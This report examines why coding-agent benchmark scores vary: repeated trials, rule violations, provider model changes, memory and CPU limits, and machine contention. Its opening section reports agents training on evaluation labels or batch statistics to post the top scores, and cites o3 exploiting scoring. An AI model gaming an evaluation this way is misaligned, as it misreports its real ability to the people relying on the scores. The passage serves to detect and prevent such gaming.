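The model with the highest AUC also isn't always the most useful. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compare two of the delivered models, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, for an imaginary team that sees a million cases a month, 1% of them positive. If the team can review 100,000 cases, the first model catches 3,714 positives and the second 3,462. If it can review only 5,000, the second catches more, 603 against 562.

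### The highest scores broke the rules

The rules allowed agents to check their progress on the evaluation set but not to train on its labels. They also forbade computing features from the batch of flights that the program is scoring, because the prediction for one flight would then depend on which other flights are in the batch. In ten of the 312 trials, the agent broke one of these rules. In five of them it trained on the evaluation labels, and the scores ranged from 0.7855 to 0.8293. In the other five it computed features from the batch, and the scores ranged from 0.7116 to 0.8036.

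The seven highest scores in the study all came from these ten trials. The best trial that followed the rules reached 0.7695.

None of the agents saw the holdout, and a model that also trains on 2006 flights may really predict other 2006 flights better. But that model had data the rules denied to everyone else, so its score is weak evidence of how well the agent did its assigned task.

The violations hardly affect the averages. Including all ten trials that broke the rules widens the range between the agents' means from 0.0095 to 0.0098. The violations matter much more to someone who keeps only the best score. Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash trained on the evaluation labels in four of its 52 trials, and all four outscored every trial in the study that followed the rules. A team that ran this agent three times and kept the highest holdout score without an audit would have about a 21% chance of picking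 one of these violations. More attempts protect against a bad result but also raise this chance, to 55% with ten attempts.

To find the violations, the researchers traced where each delivered program used evaluation labels and batch statistics, and reviewed every suspicious case. A screen that takes less work would flag any trial whose best evaluation score exceeds its holdout score by more than 0.03. On these trials, it would have missed two programs that trained on the evaluation labels and flagged two that followed the rules. It is safer to hide the evaluation labels from the agent and only let it submit predictions to a scoring program, so that it can't train on the labels.

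This also happens on tasks that don't involve flight delays. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite the evaluator METR, which found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. Counting those attempts as valid would have put o3's score well above that of human experts.

### A larger model and a later year

In the third study, replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the mean AUC by 0.0091. This gain is seven standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is smaller than the standard deviation of a single trial. A team that ran each model once would see the smaller one score higher 28% of the time, and would need about 21 trials of each to detect the gain reliably. The gain also varied by harness, from 0.0055 with OpenCode and 0.0067 with Hermes to 0.0152 with pi. The list price per trial rose about fifteenfold.

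All these scores come from flights in 2006, the year the agents had used to tune their programs. The researchers then retrained the programs from the second and third studies and applied them to a million flights from 2007.

| | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain over the starting program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Rule-abiding trials below the starting program | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |
| Median SD within an agent | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
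| Range between the six agents' means | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Gain from the best of three attempts | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

Only a third of the improvement measured on 2006 data carried over to 2007. The trials also ranked differently, with a correlation of 0.38 between 2006 and 2007 ranks within an agent. A team that picked the best of ten programs on 2006 data would still have had a better program than average for 2007, but would have lost much of the advantage it measured. Running more trials could not have revealed this, because every trial used data from the same year.

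The experiment also used only one task, so it can't show how the agents' results differ between tasks. A broader experiment suggests that the spread and the gains from retrying can be much larger on other tasks. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, ran nine agents three times each on 65 tasks. The agents had to speed up applications made of many small services, and the score is the percentage of a deliberately added slowdown that the agent removed. The overall mean was 34.8, but the best of three attempts averaged 53.7. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the best attempt was chosen using the benchmark's own score. Depending on the agent, 23 to 51% of tasks got a score of zero in one trial and a positive score in another. On one hotel-booking task, Claude Code with the model Qwen3.7-Max scored 0, 0 and 75.3.

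The ranking of agents also changed from one application to another. Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max averaged 89.8 on one of the seven applications and 0 on another. The 89.8 was the highest average any agent reached on any application. Pi, OpenCode and Hermes could easily rank in a different order on tasks other than flight delays.

### A twentyfold difference in cost

Some differences are large enough to show up in three trials. In the first study, the job cost an average of $0.08 per trial with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, although both used DeepSeek V4 Flash on the same hosting service, Ollama Cloud. These are estimates from published prices, because the researchers paid a flat rate.

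Most of the gap comes from the *prompt cache*. A harness resends the conversation with every call, so the hosting service can store the part it has already processed and charge much less for it the next time. Ollama Cloud read 97 to 98% of pi's input from the cache, but only 2 to 11% of Claude Code's. With pi's share of cached input, Claude Code would have cost about $0.20 per trial. The cache therefore accounts for a roughly ninefold difference in cost, and the rest comes from Claude Code using more tokens.

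With the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same service, Claude Code got 96 to 97% of its input from the cache, so the fault was not in Claude Code alone. The researchers did not establish why the cache failed with the older model. Costs also varied between identical trials: Hermes with DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09.

### What can change behind a model's name

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every harness and the name of every model, but they could not control what the hosting companies served under those names. Ristea and Mavroudis explain in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) that a company can change a model's weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, sampling settings, software and hardware while keeping the same name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) documents that two companies can offer the same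 open-weight model with different context windows, which limit how much text the model can take in at once. An agent's conversation grows with every tool call, so a smaller window could keep it from finishing.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often endpoints change by sending the letter "x" to 189 of them every hour for over four months and recording the probabilities of the first token in the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when an endpoint hasn't changed, for the reasons given in the previous section, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because their weights are published. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined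 to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At this rate, an endpoint has about a 1% chance of changing during the five days of the flight-delay trials, and a 35% chance within six months. The trials are therefore probably comparable with each other, but someone who repeats them next spring may well be testing a different system. The larger model's trials came a day after the smaller one's, but a same-day comparison in the first study found a similar gain of 0.0075. This is another reason to doubt that a change at the endpoint explains the larger model's gain.

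The average hides big differences between companies, and the method catches only fairly large shifts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that host the model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, it detected a change at DeepInfra in nearly every check and none at Moonshot, the model's developer. In December, it detected a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

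A dated model name may not always lead to the same system either. OpenAI's older programming interface returns a code with each response, meant to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings. The most stable name, a GPT-4o version from May 2024, had 37 different codes, and gpt-4.1 had 223. The model may behave the same under many of these codes. OpenAI does not publish exactly what they mean, and Chauvin and colleagues found no lasting shift at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked in 2025. But outsiders can't use the codes to confirm that a model name still leads to the system an earlier paper tested.

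Real changes can be hard to distinguish from chance. According to InfoQ (2025), three infrastructure bugs made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025, and at first this looked like normal variation. Changes to the Claude Code harness caused a similar problem in spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort and introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations. In April, it added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words. The model service had not changed, so an evaluator who used Claude with another harness, or with an older version of Claude Code and a fixed effort setting, should have seen no difference.

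Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the users' complaints at first. Weeks of internal testing had also found no harm from the 25-word limit, but scores later fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set. If that means three percentage points, detecting such a drop on SWE-bench Verified would take about four full runs of each version, given the typical spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

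## Memory and CPU limits on Terminal-Bench

A score can also change when the model and harness stay the same. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cloud cluster, its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Gian Segato traces the mismatch to how the cluster enforced memory and CPU limits, and measures how much such limits can change a score.

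### How a brief memory spike ends a trial

Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a recommended amount of memory and number of processors. Anthropic's cluster uses Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, which takes two settings for each resource. The *guaranteed allocation* is the amount Kubernetes reserves before the container starts, and the *limit* is the most the container may use. According to Kubernetes on AWS's *Container resource limits*, a processor limit only slows a container down by restricting its processor time. But if a process reaches the memory limit, the operating system kills it, which often stops the whole container.

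Anthropic had entered the recommended value for both settings, which left no headroom. Suppose the recommended value is 2 GB and the agent starts a test suite that needs 2.3 GB for one second. The system kills the container and ends the trial, even if the machine has 100 GB free. The leaderboard used a different sandbox provider, which lets containers briefly exceed their allocation, so the same trial would have continued.

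Such spikes are normal for coding agents. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the memory use of Claude Code in 144 trials on software tasks, with no limits in place. The harness itself used a steady 185 MB or so. Test suites and package installations pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for only a second or two at a time. In the most extreme trial, on the medical imaging library pydicom, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. A limit of half that peak would have ended the trial, even though it would have been more than seven times the average.

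Memory can also build up when an agent repeats a command. In most of the trials, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in the worst case 502 MB from earlier attempts was never released. A limit high enough for the first run may therefore be too low for a later one.

### Six resource settings

Segato ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting used the recommended values as both the guaranteed allocation and the limit, and the loosest had no limit. The p-values in the table give the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the setting had no effect on the score.

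| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (1x) | 5.8% | |
| Limit at three times the recommendation (3x) | 2.1% | just under 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the limit to 3x prevented crashes in 3.7% of trials, an effect that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The score rose by less than 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Segato found that most of the agents that crashed under strict limits had not been heading toward a correct solution.

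Above 3x, errors dropped by another 1.6 points while the score gained almost 4, so even if every trial saved from an error succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. Segato's explanation is that agents could now use approaches that only work with plenty of resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites. Scores on tasks such as rstan-to-pystan and compile-compcert improved significantly. Extra processors may also have helped by letting slow builds finish before the time limit, but the experiment did not vary memory and processors separately.

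The task bn-fit-modify shows how a memory limit can favour one agent over another, even when both take reasonable approaches. It requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory, so they can pass under the tight limits too.

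It is debatable whether such a crash is a fault in the test or a mistake by the agent, and evaluators count crashes differently. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, excludes runs interrupted by infrastructure failures but scores runs in which the agent caused the memory shortage. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) counts every failure against the agent, whatever the cause. The way crashes are counted can affect a score as much as the limit does. If an agent solves 60% of all trials and 5.8% of all trials crash, excluding the crashed trials raises its score to 63.7%.

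### How firm the turning point is

Segato doesn't report how many trials each of the six settings had, but the p-values give a rough estimate. A p-value of 0.40 corresponds to a difference of 0.84 standard errors, so if the difference is just under 2 points, its standard error is about 2.3 points. By the simple formula, ten trials per task would give roughly that standard error. The overall gain of 6 points is then 2.6 standard errors, which is consistent with the reported p < 0.01.

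Segato gives no p-value for the gain from 3x to no limit, but by the same calculation it is only about 1.7 standard errors, with p just under 0.1. So the experiment is good evidence that removing the limits raises the score, but weaker evidence that the rise starts around 3x instead of building gradually from the strict setting. The case for a turning point there depends more on the mechanism and on individual tasks like bn-fit-modify.

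Anthropic also tested SWE-bench, running 227 problems ten times each and varying only the memory. Scores rose with each increase in memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. A smaller effect than on Terminal-Bench makes sense, because SWE-bench tasks need less memory. The 1.54-point difference could also be chance. If scores vary as much from run to run as Bjarnason and colleagues typically found, the difference between two ten-run averages on 227 tasks has a standard deviation of about 1 point. However, the steady rise across the intermediate settings is some evidence that the effect is real.

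### Models from other companies

Segato repeated the main experiment with other Claude models and found an effect in the same direction each time, though its size varied. The post says that the trend seems to hold for other companies' models but that Anthropic has not tested this rigorously.

Gupta and colleagues provide a broader test. They ran 13 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times with the benchmark's limits and five times with the memory and time limits removed. All 13 scored higher without the limits. If the limits made no difference, that would happen about once in 8,000 experiments. The average gain was 5.6 points for the six Claude models and 5.7 for the other seven:

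| Model | With limits (%) | Without limits (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 68.8 | 73.7 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4.2 | 52.4 | 56.4 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6 | 66.3 | 2.7 |

The researchers lifted the memory and time limits together, so this result doesn't confirm that memory alone has the same effect on other companies' models. Time probably mattered more, because most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly ran out of time under the official limits, such as building Doom for an unusual type of processor.

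The limits didn't affect all models equally. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.7 points without them. GPT-5.2 trailed GPT-5.2 Codex by 6.1 points with the limits and led it by 0.9 points without them. Each of these scores has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points or more, so chance may have contributed to the reversal.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. It reran Terminal-Bench with repaired tasks and a four-hour time limit, about four times the original. Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. The gap between them grew by about 3 points, though the repairs may account for some of the increase.

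### Publishing both limits

Segato recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed allocation for each task and the limit at which the system kills the container. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb short spikes and narrow enough that an agent scores about the same at either value. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Segato proposes a limit of three times the guaranteed allocation, which removes nearly two thirds of the infrastructure errors. Other benchmarks will need a different multiple, and evaluators should report the one they use.

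Anthropic followed this advice in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, guaranteeing the recommended resources and setting the limit at three times that amount. In 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers found that eight of the 89 tasks had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently, which they reported with version 2.1. They later used Segato's calibration method for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

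One weakness of the method is that running fewer trials makes its criterion easier to meet. The scores at the two ends should differ by no more than noise, and fewer trials mean more noise. Segato's own comparison has a standard error of 2.3 points, so it is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points at 3x to a gain of about 6. By the simple formula, an evaluator would need about 50 trials per task at each end to show that the two ends differ by less than 2 points, even if the true difference were zero. A better rule would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require enough trials to rule out anything larger.

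Publishing the limits also helps only if they match what the sandbox does. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, the prompt gives the agent a memory limit of 8 GB. The paper discloses that the system records this limit but does not enforce it, and that memory use sometimes exceeds it. Without that disclosure, someone rebuilding the setup could easily enforce the limit and get more crashes.

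Some developers allow far more processors and memory than Anthropic does. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which presents two coding models, gives every Terminal-Bench 2.0 sandbox 32 processors and 48 GB of memory, compared with one processor and 2 GB in Harbor's sample file. The report mostly compares its models' scores with those that other developers published from their own setups, so part of any difference could come from the machines.

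### Whether three points is enough

Segato advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know that the setups match, because moderate changes in resources moved the score by almost 2 points, and simple confidence intervals "already span 1–2 percentage points" before differences in resources are counted.

The second figure is too low for most Terminal-Bench results. With a pass rate of 65%, the simple formula from the first section gives:

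| Trials per task | Trials in total | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Smallest significant gap between two agents (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 5.1 | ±9.9 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 445 | 2.3 | ±4.4 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 890 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 1,335 | 1.3 | ±2.6 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 2,225 | 1.0 | ±2.0 | 2.8 |

Anthropic used 445 trials for Mythos Preview and 1,335 for Opus 4.6, according to the Opus 4.6 system card. "1–2 points" would be about right for the standard error of such scores, but the 95% margin is twice as wide. The figure fits the 95% margin on SWE-bench Verified, which has more than five times as many tasks. In Gupta and colleagues' results, five runs usually give a margin of 1.5 to 2 points on SWE-bench Verified and about 4 to 4.6 points on Terminal-Bench with its memory and CPU limits enforced.

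The simple formula is somewhat too strict for comparing two agents on the same tasks. If the tasks' difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, the smallest significant gap with five trials per task falls from about 6 points to about 5, which is still well above 3. A 3-point rule is therefore reasonable for SWE-bench Verified with several runs, or for Terminal-Bench with about 20 trials per task. With the usual five trials, readers should doubt even gaps larger than 3 points, including those between agents that ran on identical machines. Running one agent with no resource limits and the other with strict ones could by itself produce a gap of 6 points.

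Claude Opus 4.6 has two scores in the same harness, Terminus 2. Anthropic measured 65.4%, while TechInformed reported a leaderboard entry of 62.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The difference could be due to chance, but it affects how Opus 4.6 compares with GPT-5.2 Codex, which Anthropic measured at 64.7% in OpenAI's own harness. Opus 4.6 is ahead by Anthropic's score and behind by the leaderboard's.

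### Slow responses and the time of day

Segato mentions other possible influences, including cluster condition, hardware type, network connection and how many trials run at once, which the next section covers. Anthropic noticed anecdotally that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, but it has not measured the effect.

Terminal-Bench limits how long an agent can work, so a busy model service may lower scores by leaving time for fewer steps. Anthropic describes this sensitivity to delays in its Mythos Preview results, and for that reason it ran the benchmark through the service its customers use. A company testing its own model could instead avoid the delays by reserving hardware, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

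If the time of day matters, running more trials in one evening won't average out its effect, because a slow service affects all of them. Segato recommends spreading runs over several days and times of day, and Anthropic ran its 1,335 trials of Opus 4.6 in three batches at different times.

That won't help if the model service has changed permanently. Anthropic left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of its test with longer time limits because it had trouble reproducing the model's earlier scores, including those it had measured itself in February, which had matched the published figure. Anthropic did not give a cause. Slower responses or a change to the model behind the same name could explain the problem.

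## Busy machines and benchmarks scored by running time

An evaluator can publish a sandbox's memory and CPU limits, but the load on the underlying machine changes from minute to minute. If several sandboxes share a computer, a test suite that takes 20 seconds on an otherwise idle machine may take 40 while other sandboxes are compiling code. On an ordinary benchmark, the delay matters only if something times out or the slow result misleads the agent. But when the agent's task is to make code faster, the score is the running time, so any slowdown from other sandboxes affects the result.

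### How sandboxes slow each other down

Evaluators put many sandboxes on one machine because each sandbox is mostly idle while its agent waits for the model. In a simple example from *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), two agents that each need a processor every other second can take turns on one, which halves the cost. *Overcommitting* a machine means assigning its sandboxes more processors or memory in total than it has. This works until several agents start a build at the same moment.

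The sandboxes then also compete for memory and other shared resources. When memory runs short, the operating system either kills a process, as in the previous section, or moves data to disk, which delays later commands that need it. Sandboxes also push each other's data out of the processor's cache, a small and very fast memory, and wait for their turn to use the disk and the network. Reserving cores doesn't prevent all of this. Li and colleagues found no ready-made way to divide memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processors, so one sandbox can slow down another that has its own cores.

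Delays turn into failures wherever there is a time limit. A command can exceed the harness's limit, the agent can run out of total time, or the container can fail to start in time. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) points out that the process enforcing a time limit often runs on the same machine, so load also affects when it detects that time is up.

Some tests depend on timing even without an explicit limit. For example, a test might give a small web server two seconds to start, which is enough on an idle machine but too little on a busy one. Developers call a test *flaky* if it passes only sometimes. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier research showing that available computing resources affect test and build results. An agent that sees a timing failure may try to fix code that was already correct.

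The agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a timing. Li and colleagues describe a profiling job that requests ten cores but gets only six for most of its run. The measurement then partly reflects other jobs on the machine, and the agent may mistake a change in their load for a change in the program's speed. In *Accelerate Bench*, one agent's build of the simulation program GROMACS ran 2.12 times as fast as the original with four threads but only 0.71 times as fast with one. An agent that got one core's worth of processor time during its test could easily discard a good change.

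A program can also slow itself down by running too many threads. Another agent in the same benchmark wrote a parallel version of the simulation library Palabos. By default, the program detected all 192 of the host's processors, far more than its sandbox could use, and took 11 minutes to run. With four threads, it took 1.5 seconds.

### Scores on an overcommitted machine

Li and colleagues measured how overcommitting affects running times and scores. They define *tool-call fidelity* as how well a sandbox preserves the result and running time that a tool call would have with all its promised resources. In their experiments, a call meets the standard if it takes less than 10% longer than its reference time, which is the slowest of five runs on a machine with reserved resources. They exclude calls with a reference time under one second.

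The researchers first recorded agents at work, using Claude Code with either Claude Sonnet 5.5 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They then replayed the recordings, feeding the saved model replies to the harness while the tool calls ran for real, so each way of sharing the machine had to handle the same commands. The sandboxes had 56 processor cores and 112 GB of memory in total.

| Workload | Recorded tasks | Resources per sandbox | Sandboxes in the test | New sandbox every |
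|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune (speeding up algorithms) | 50 | 8 cores, 16 GB | 100 | 15 s |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 50 | 2–16 cores, 4–16 GB | 400 | 3 s |
| Terminal-Bench Science (data analysis and simulation) | 50 | 1–4 cores, 2–16 GB | 100 | 15 s |

*Strict reservation* starts a sandbox only if its full allocation is free, so seven AlgoTune sandboxes fill the machine. The overcommit policies start another sandbox whenever measured use is below 60, 80 or 100% of capacity, depending on the policy, and do not intervene once it is running. On Terminal-Bench Science with Sonnet 5.5, strict reservation used an average of only 23% of the processors over six hours. The 80% overcommit policy started all the sandboxes within the first hour and then kept the processors at 100% for the next hour.

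TideSand, Li and colleagues' system, schedules individual tool calls. It sits between the harness and the model and holds back any reply that contains a demanding command until the machine has room for it. If memory runs short, it moves the data of waiting sandboxes to disk and restores it before their next command. If the machine still becomes saturated, it can stop some commands and rerun them later. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, and on AlgoTune with Sonnet 5.5 it kept 93 to 96% of them within the 10% margin. A competing scheme that performed much like the loosest overcommit policy kept 52 to 84% within that margin, depending on the workload.

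From inside the sandbox, the extra wait looks like a slow model. But it still counts against a wall-clock limit, so on a benchmark with tight limits this method could replace distorted timings with timeouts. A flat eight-hour limit, discussed in the next section, leaves much more room.

To see the effect on scores, the researchers used the benchmark's verifier to rescore the agents' final AlgoTune programs under each policy. The table shows how scores on 32 tasks differed from those in a run under strict reservation.

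| Policy for the second scoring | Mean change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reservation again | +1% | 5% |
| TideSand | −4% | 14% |
| Overcommitted machine | +77% | 278% |

Contention changed scores in both directions. A busy machine can raise a score because AlgoTune scores are based on speedup over a reference program. Suppose the reference takes 10 seconds and the agent's program takes 5, a 2x speedup. If contention doubles only the reference's time, the measured speedup rises to 4x, a gain of 100%. If it doubles only the time of the agent's program, the measured speedup falls to 1x, a loss of 50%. Even if the two cases are equally likely, the average change is +25%, which may help explain why the mean in the table is positive.

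The mean of +77% is uncertain. With 32 tasks and a standard deviation of 278%, its standard error is about 49 percentage points, so the mean is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Li and colleagues report that TideSand reduces the error 19-fold, which is 77 divided by 4. The standard deviations are better evidence for the improvement, and their ratio is similar, about 20 to 1. TideSand's spread is still nearly three times that of a second strictly reserved run, although Li and colleagues call the two almost indistinguishable.

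### How many trials to run at once

Other evaluators limit the number of trials that run together. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran four at a time on one host, because containers compete for resources and model services limit how many requests they accept. Even so, between 2.5 and 5.5% of trials with its main harness ended in an error before the agent could start. Some failed because large containers took too long to start, and others because of a bug in the harness.

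The number of test environments a machine can safely run at once can be much lower than memory use suggests. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) used a machine with eight virtual processors and 16 GB of memory to test agents that configure computer networks. They estimated that 25 to 45 environments would fit into memory, but only about four to six were practical because processor use surges when several restart together.

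Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran eight jobs at a time on a workstation, giving each two processors and 10 GB, and finished about 250 jobs an hour. To keep load from favouring one agent, Nguyen put all the agents in a single queue and alternated between them, so that they shared the same load and time of day. This requires nothing extra and protects the comparison even if the absolute scores shift.

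There is much less direct evidence on load than on fixed limits. Segato's experiment and the 13-model comparison in the previous section changed the limits and measured the pass rates of live agents. Li and colleagues varied the load, but their replays fixed the agents' decisions in advance. Their experiment therefore can't show how often a misleading timing leads an agent to a wrong decision, and they report changes in score only for AlgoTune.

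*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* provides some evidence from training, where programs timed in sandboxes on the training machines gave unstable results for the same code and tests. With a time limit of 0.1 seconds, an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model scored higher than one trained to write fast code, although more careful measurements put the trained model ahead at strict limits. But these models wrote single programs and did not work as agents.

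The effect of load on an ordinary pass rate is therefore still largely unknown. It is probably small if commands are short and time limits are generous. In Li and colleagues' experiment, running times differed least between the policies on Terminal-Bench, because its tool calls are short and rarely saturate the machine.

### 740 reference patches on four kinds of machine

Apart from load, a timing may fail to replicate because the processor is different. A change that speeds up a program on one processor may do little on another. In three benchmarks scored by running time, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, agents have to speed up real open-source projects. Each task comes with a *reference patch*, an optimisation from the project's history, which shows that a faster version exists.

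In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked whether the reference patches still work as reported. They applied all 740 patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. Each type had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, but some used Intel processors and others AMD, and Google had introduced the types between 2019 and 2025. No agent took part, so any variation came from the machines, the software or the measurements.

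| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Usable result in all 12 replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Patch faster than the original code in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Benchmark's own rule satisfied in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Median standard deviation across replays (points) | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The fourth row applies the rule each benchmark originally used to admit its tasks. GSO requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast, or 1.1 times for tasks with few tests. SWE-Perf times each test 20 times, removes outliers, and requires a statistical test to support a gain of more than 5%. SWE-fficiency requires the average time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the patched program's timings.

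SWE-Perf lost 129 of its 140 tasks, even though its timings varied less from replay to replay than those of the other two benchmarks. Most of its patches have almost no measurable effect. For 101 of the 138 tasks with usable results, the median change was within five points of zero. A variation of 1.4 points doesn't matter when a patch halves the running time, but it can easily hide a gain of a fraction of a percent.

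The SWE-Perf figures count only the gain that the statistical test supports, whereas the other two columns use plain ratios of running times. The typical SWE-Perf patch may therefore save more than 0.03%, and the SWE-Perf standard deviation isn't strictly comparable with the other two. This doesn't change the main conclusion, since a large speedup would have passed the test.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the choice of tests is responsible. SWE-Perf uses the projects' existing unit tests, most of which check correctness and may spend little time in the code that the patch improves. If a patch doubles the speed of a function that accounts for 2% of a test's running time, the whole test gets only 1% faster. GSO and SWE-fficiency use workloads chosen or written to exercise the slow code. The way SWE-Perf selected tasks may also have contributed. Its builders admitted tasks if the measured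 gain exceeded a threshold, which favours tasks whose gain was overestimated by chance, and that error doesn't carry over to another machine.

GSO's drop from 91 tasks to 39 has more to do with the strictness of the audit. A single slow test in any of the 12 replays disqualifies a task. If a task had ten tests, each with a 99% chance of clearing the threshold in a given replay, it would pass all 12 replays only 30% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion may reject usable tasks. Many of the 52 rejected tasks could still be useful if they were timed more often or judged against a less abrupt threshold.

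### The same results under another scoring rule

GSO and SWE-fficiency also turn running times into scores in different ways. GSO counts the share of tasks on which the agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference patch. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference patch's speedup, so that 1 means equally fast, and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios:

score = N / Σᵢ (1/rᵢ),

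where N is the number of tasks and rᵢ is the ratio on task i, with a minimum of 0.001.

Very low ratios pull the harmonic mean down sharply because it divides the number of tasks by the sum of the ratios' reciprocals. A task that matches the reference adds 1 to that sum, and a task at the minimum ratio adds 1,000. If the other 497 tasks all matched the reference, one such failure would lower the score from 1 to 0.33.

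Real results show the same effect. Claude Opus 4.5 led the SWE-fficiency ranking with a score of 0.225. One task, with a ratio of 0.00134, made up a third of the model's sum. If the model had matched the reference on that task alone, its score would have been 0.339. For the eight agents that appear on both leaderboards, the ten worst tasks make up 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum.

Chen and colleagues recalculated the SWE-fficiency scores with a minimum ratio of 0.5, so that no task can add more than 2. These are the ranks of the eight agents, all of which use the harness OpenHands:

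| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency, official | SWE-fficiency, minimum 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings disagree on 9 of the 28 pairs of agents. With the milder penalty, SWE-fficiency disagrees with GSO on only three, so much of the apparent conflict comes from how SWE-fficiency scores its worst results. Chen and colleagues don't recommend 0.5 as the correct value, and a company that can't tolerate a single very slow program may well prefer the official rule.

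Nobody reran an agent or repeated a timing for this comparison. But a severe penalty also makes a score more sensitive to chance failures. SWE-fficiency treats a patch that fails its tests as if the agent had changed nothing, so if the reference patch is 700 times faster than the original code, one flaky test can add 700 to the sum. *Accelerate Bench* judged 173 finished programs twice more, and ten passed the correctness checks in one judgment and failed in the other. Seven of the ten had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and the other three failed to run in one of the two judgments.

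### A 5% speedup with 4% noise

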